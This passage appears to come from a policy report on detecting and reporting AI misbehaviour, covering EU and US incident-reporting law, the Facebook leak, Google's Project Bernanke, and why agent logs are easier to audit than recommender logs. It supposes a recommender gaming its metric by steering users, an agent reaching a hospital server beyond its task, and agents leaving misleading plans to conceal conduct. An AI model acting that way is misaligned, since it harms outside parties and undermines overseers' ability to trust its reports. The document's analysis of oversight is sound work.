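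The list of high-risk uses leaves out ordinary recommenders and ad bidders. The European Parliament had proposed including the recommenders of the largest social media platforms, but the final law omitted them. The list does include systems meant for targeting job ads, so a skew like the one Ali and colleagues found in Facebook's delivery of ads for lumber jobs might be reportable if it broke discrimination law. It also includes controllers that act as safety components in the supply of electricity or heating, but probably not a program that cools an office building.

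Article 73 requires the provider to report once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Establishing this is harder than noticing that an air bag inflated. In the invented example, only 4.8 percent of cases were correctly attributed. If every company obeyed a duty to report those cases, the detection probability would rise from 2.4 to 4.8 percent. The duty could raise it further if the threat of penalties made companies look harder, but it could also make some companies reluctant to look.

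California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Such deception is close to what this report calls concealment. But a recommender isn't a general-purpose model, and learning to narrow people's tastes doesn't create a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 with a 72-hour deadline, also applies to frontier models.

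| Rule | What triggers a report | Who files | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order | A crash of a listed kind with the system recently engaged | Named manufacturers and operators | Monthly data, with some details withheld |
| US aviation reports | Someone's belief that safety was compromised | Any aviation worker who chooses to | A selection without identifying details |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a likely causal link to a high-risk system | The system's provider | No general duty to publish reports |
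| California's frontier law | A critical safety incident | Developers of frontier models | Anonymized annual summaries from 2027 |

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to covering a recommender that games its metric. The largest platforms must assess the systemic risks of their recommenders every year, undergo independent audits and publish reports on both, although they can remove confidential material. A platform that had measured steering and considered it a risk to users' mental well-being would have to address it. But the company decides which experiments to run, and no specific measurement triggers a report, so an honest assessment by a company that had never tested for steering would contain nothing about it.

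If an ad bidder gets credit for sales it didn't cause, the rules most likely to apply are the contract with the advertiser or the general law on deceptive business practices. Neither requires the company to check for the problem.

### The Facebook leak

In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles based on internal Facebook documents. The following month, Frances Haugen, a former product manager on the company's civic integrity team, identified herself as the source. She had copied thousands of pages and given them to Congress and the SEC. Facebook had changed its ranking formula in January 2018, so more than three and a half years passed before outsiders could read what its employees had learned about the consequences.

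Haugen had the two advantages that Dyck, Morse and Zingales associated with whistleblowing in corporate fraud: access to the documents and a possible financial reward, which may or may not have influenced her. The SEC pays people whose information leads to large penalties. Because the SEC enforces securities law, her complaints had to focus on whether Facebook had misled investors. An engineer who reported that a recommender was steering users would have to make the same kind of argument, and it might fail if the company had never made a public statement about steering.

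Her most useful contribution was to make the findings public. Facebook's researchers had already run the experiments, recognized the problems and written them up in documents that many employees could read. A leak can't reveal a finding that nobody inside the company has made. If no one at a video platform has compared the tastes of long-term users with those of a holdout group, even an employee who copied every file would have nothing to publish about steering except the raw logs, which would be enormous and full of private information.

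The leak is therefore decent evidence that a large company's internal research on ranking can become public. It is weaker evidence about companies that do little research or let only a few people read it. Other companies could respond to Facebook's experience by restricting access, which would make the next leak less likely.

### Project Bernanke

Lawsuits can expose documents that no employee has leaked. Google runs both a tool that buys ads for advertisers and an exchange where publishers sell ad space. Under a program called Project Bernanke, Google used data on past bids in the exchange to help customers of its own buying tool win more auctions. Google ran the program for years without telling publishers, and the program brought in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to Fox Business' *Google’s secret ‘Project Bernanke’ revealed in Texas antitrust case*.

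The program was at least seven years old when it became widely known. Engadget's *Google allegedly gave its ad system an advantage with a special project* cites an internal presentation from 2013 that projected \$230 million from the program that year. Texas and other states sued Google in December 2020, with the sensitive parts of their complaint blacked out. In the spring of 2021, Google accidentally left some of that material readable when it filed its answer, and reporters found it. A judge let Google file a redacted version, according to ITPro's *Google secretly gamed its own ad system, lawsuit claims*, but *The Wall Street Journal* had already seen the original.

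Investigators had already done most of their work before this clerical error. MediaPost observed that the slip added little beyond the program's name, the \$230 million figure and the fact that publishers hadn't been told. The complaint already gave an example in which an advertiser using Google's tool offers \$10 per thousand showings on *USA Today*'s website and beats a rival who offers \$12. In October 2021, Judge P. Kevin Castel unsealed most of the complaint after rejecting Google's argument that privacy required the redactions, AdExchanger's *Dominance And Collusion* reported.

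Google acknowledged the program but denied wrongdoing. A spokesperson called the complaint inaccurate and legally weak, according to AdExchanger's *More details revealed on Project Bernanke and Jedi Blue*. The filings are good evidence that the program existed and that Google had not disclosed it, however a court rules on the states' claim that it was unfair.

The most discouraging fact for detection is how long publishers went without knowing, although they had money at stake in every auction. Like the advertisers in the FTC's suit over Amazon's ad auctions, they couldn't compare the actual outcome with what might have happened otherwise. A publisher that earned \$10 for a thousand showings had no record of the \$12 it might have earned.

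Lawyers could find Project Bernanke more easily because people had designed it, as they had Amazon's Project Nessie. It had a name they could search for and a presentation with a revenue forecast. If a bidding model trained to increase Google's revenue had instead learned to favor the same customers, there might be no document describing the conduct, because nobody would have known about it. The only trace might be a line such as "new model, revenue up 0.4 percent" in one of thousands of launch reports.

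Lawyers could still look for such a case, but they would have to request technical evidence rather than search emails for a plan. They could ask for the results of every experiment that raised revenue without a clear explanation, along with the models involved and the logs needed to retest them. They would have to ask before the company deleted the old models, and a judge would have to agree that the request was worth the cost.

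### The more readable records of language-model agents

Language-model agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, visiting websites and using other software. Misbehavior by these agents is often much easier to document than misbehavior by recommender systems, for reasons that have little to do with which kind of system behaves better.

If a company tells an agent to test the security of a practice server and the agent connects to a hospital's server instead, the company's log will normally contain the command, the server's address, the time and the reply. Many agents also write out their plans in ordinary language. An engineer who reads this record can tell within minutes that the agent accessed a server without permission. A single connection is enough evidence, so the engineer doesn't need a control group or data from a million users. The hospital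 has its own record of the connection, so it could discover the problem even if the company never looked.

A recommender's log might show that at 9:14 p.m. it chose video 48,213 for one user, with a probability of 0.07. The choice breaks no rule, and the log contains no statement of a plan because the system produces scores or video codes, not sentences. Detecting steering would require the kind of group comparison described earlier, and no outside organization has a copy of the log.

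Readable logs don't guarantee quick discovery. If a company runs a million agent sessions and nobody reads the logs, evidence of a break-in can go unnoticed in the files for months until a victim complains or someone searches for it. A late search can still succeed, because the address in an old command is as readable as when the agent typed it. A search for steering that starts a year later may fail, because the company may have overwritten the model and never kept a comparison group.

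The written plans may also be unreliable. An agent's stated reason may not be what caused its behavior, and an agent that learned to conceal its conduct might leave misleading text. The commands and the other organization's records are stronger evidence because they show what the agent did.

Comparing the number of public cases for the two kinds of system is therefore misleading. If agents and recommenders each misbehaved in 50 cases, and the probability of detection was 0.5 for agents and 0.024 for recommenders, we would expect about 25 public reports about agents and about one about recommenders.
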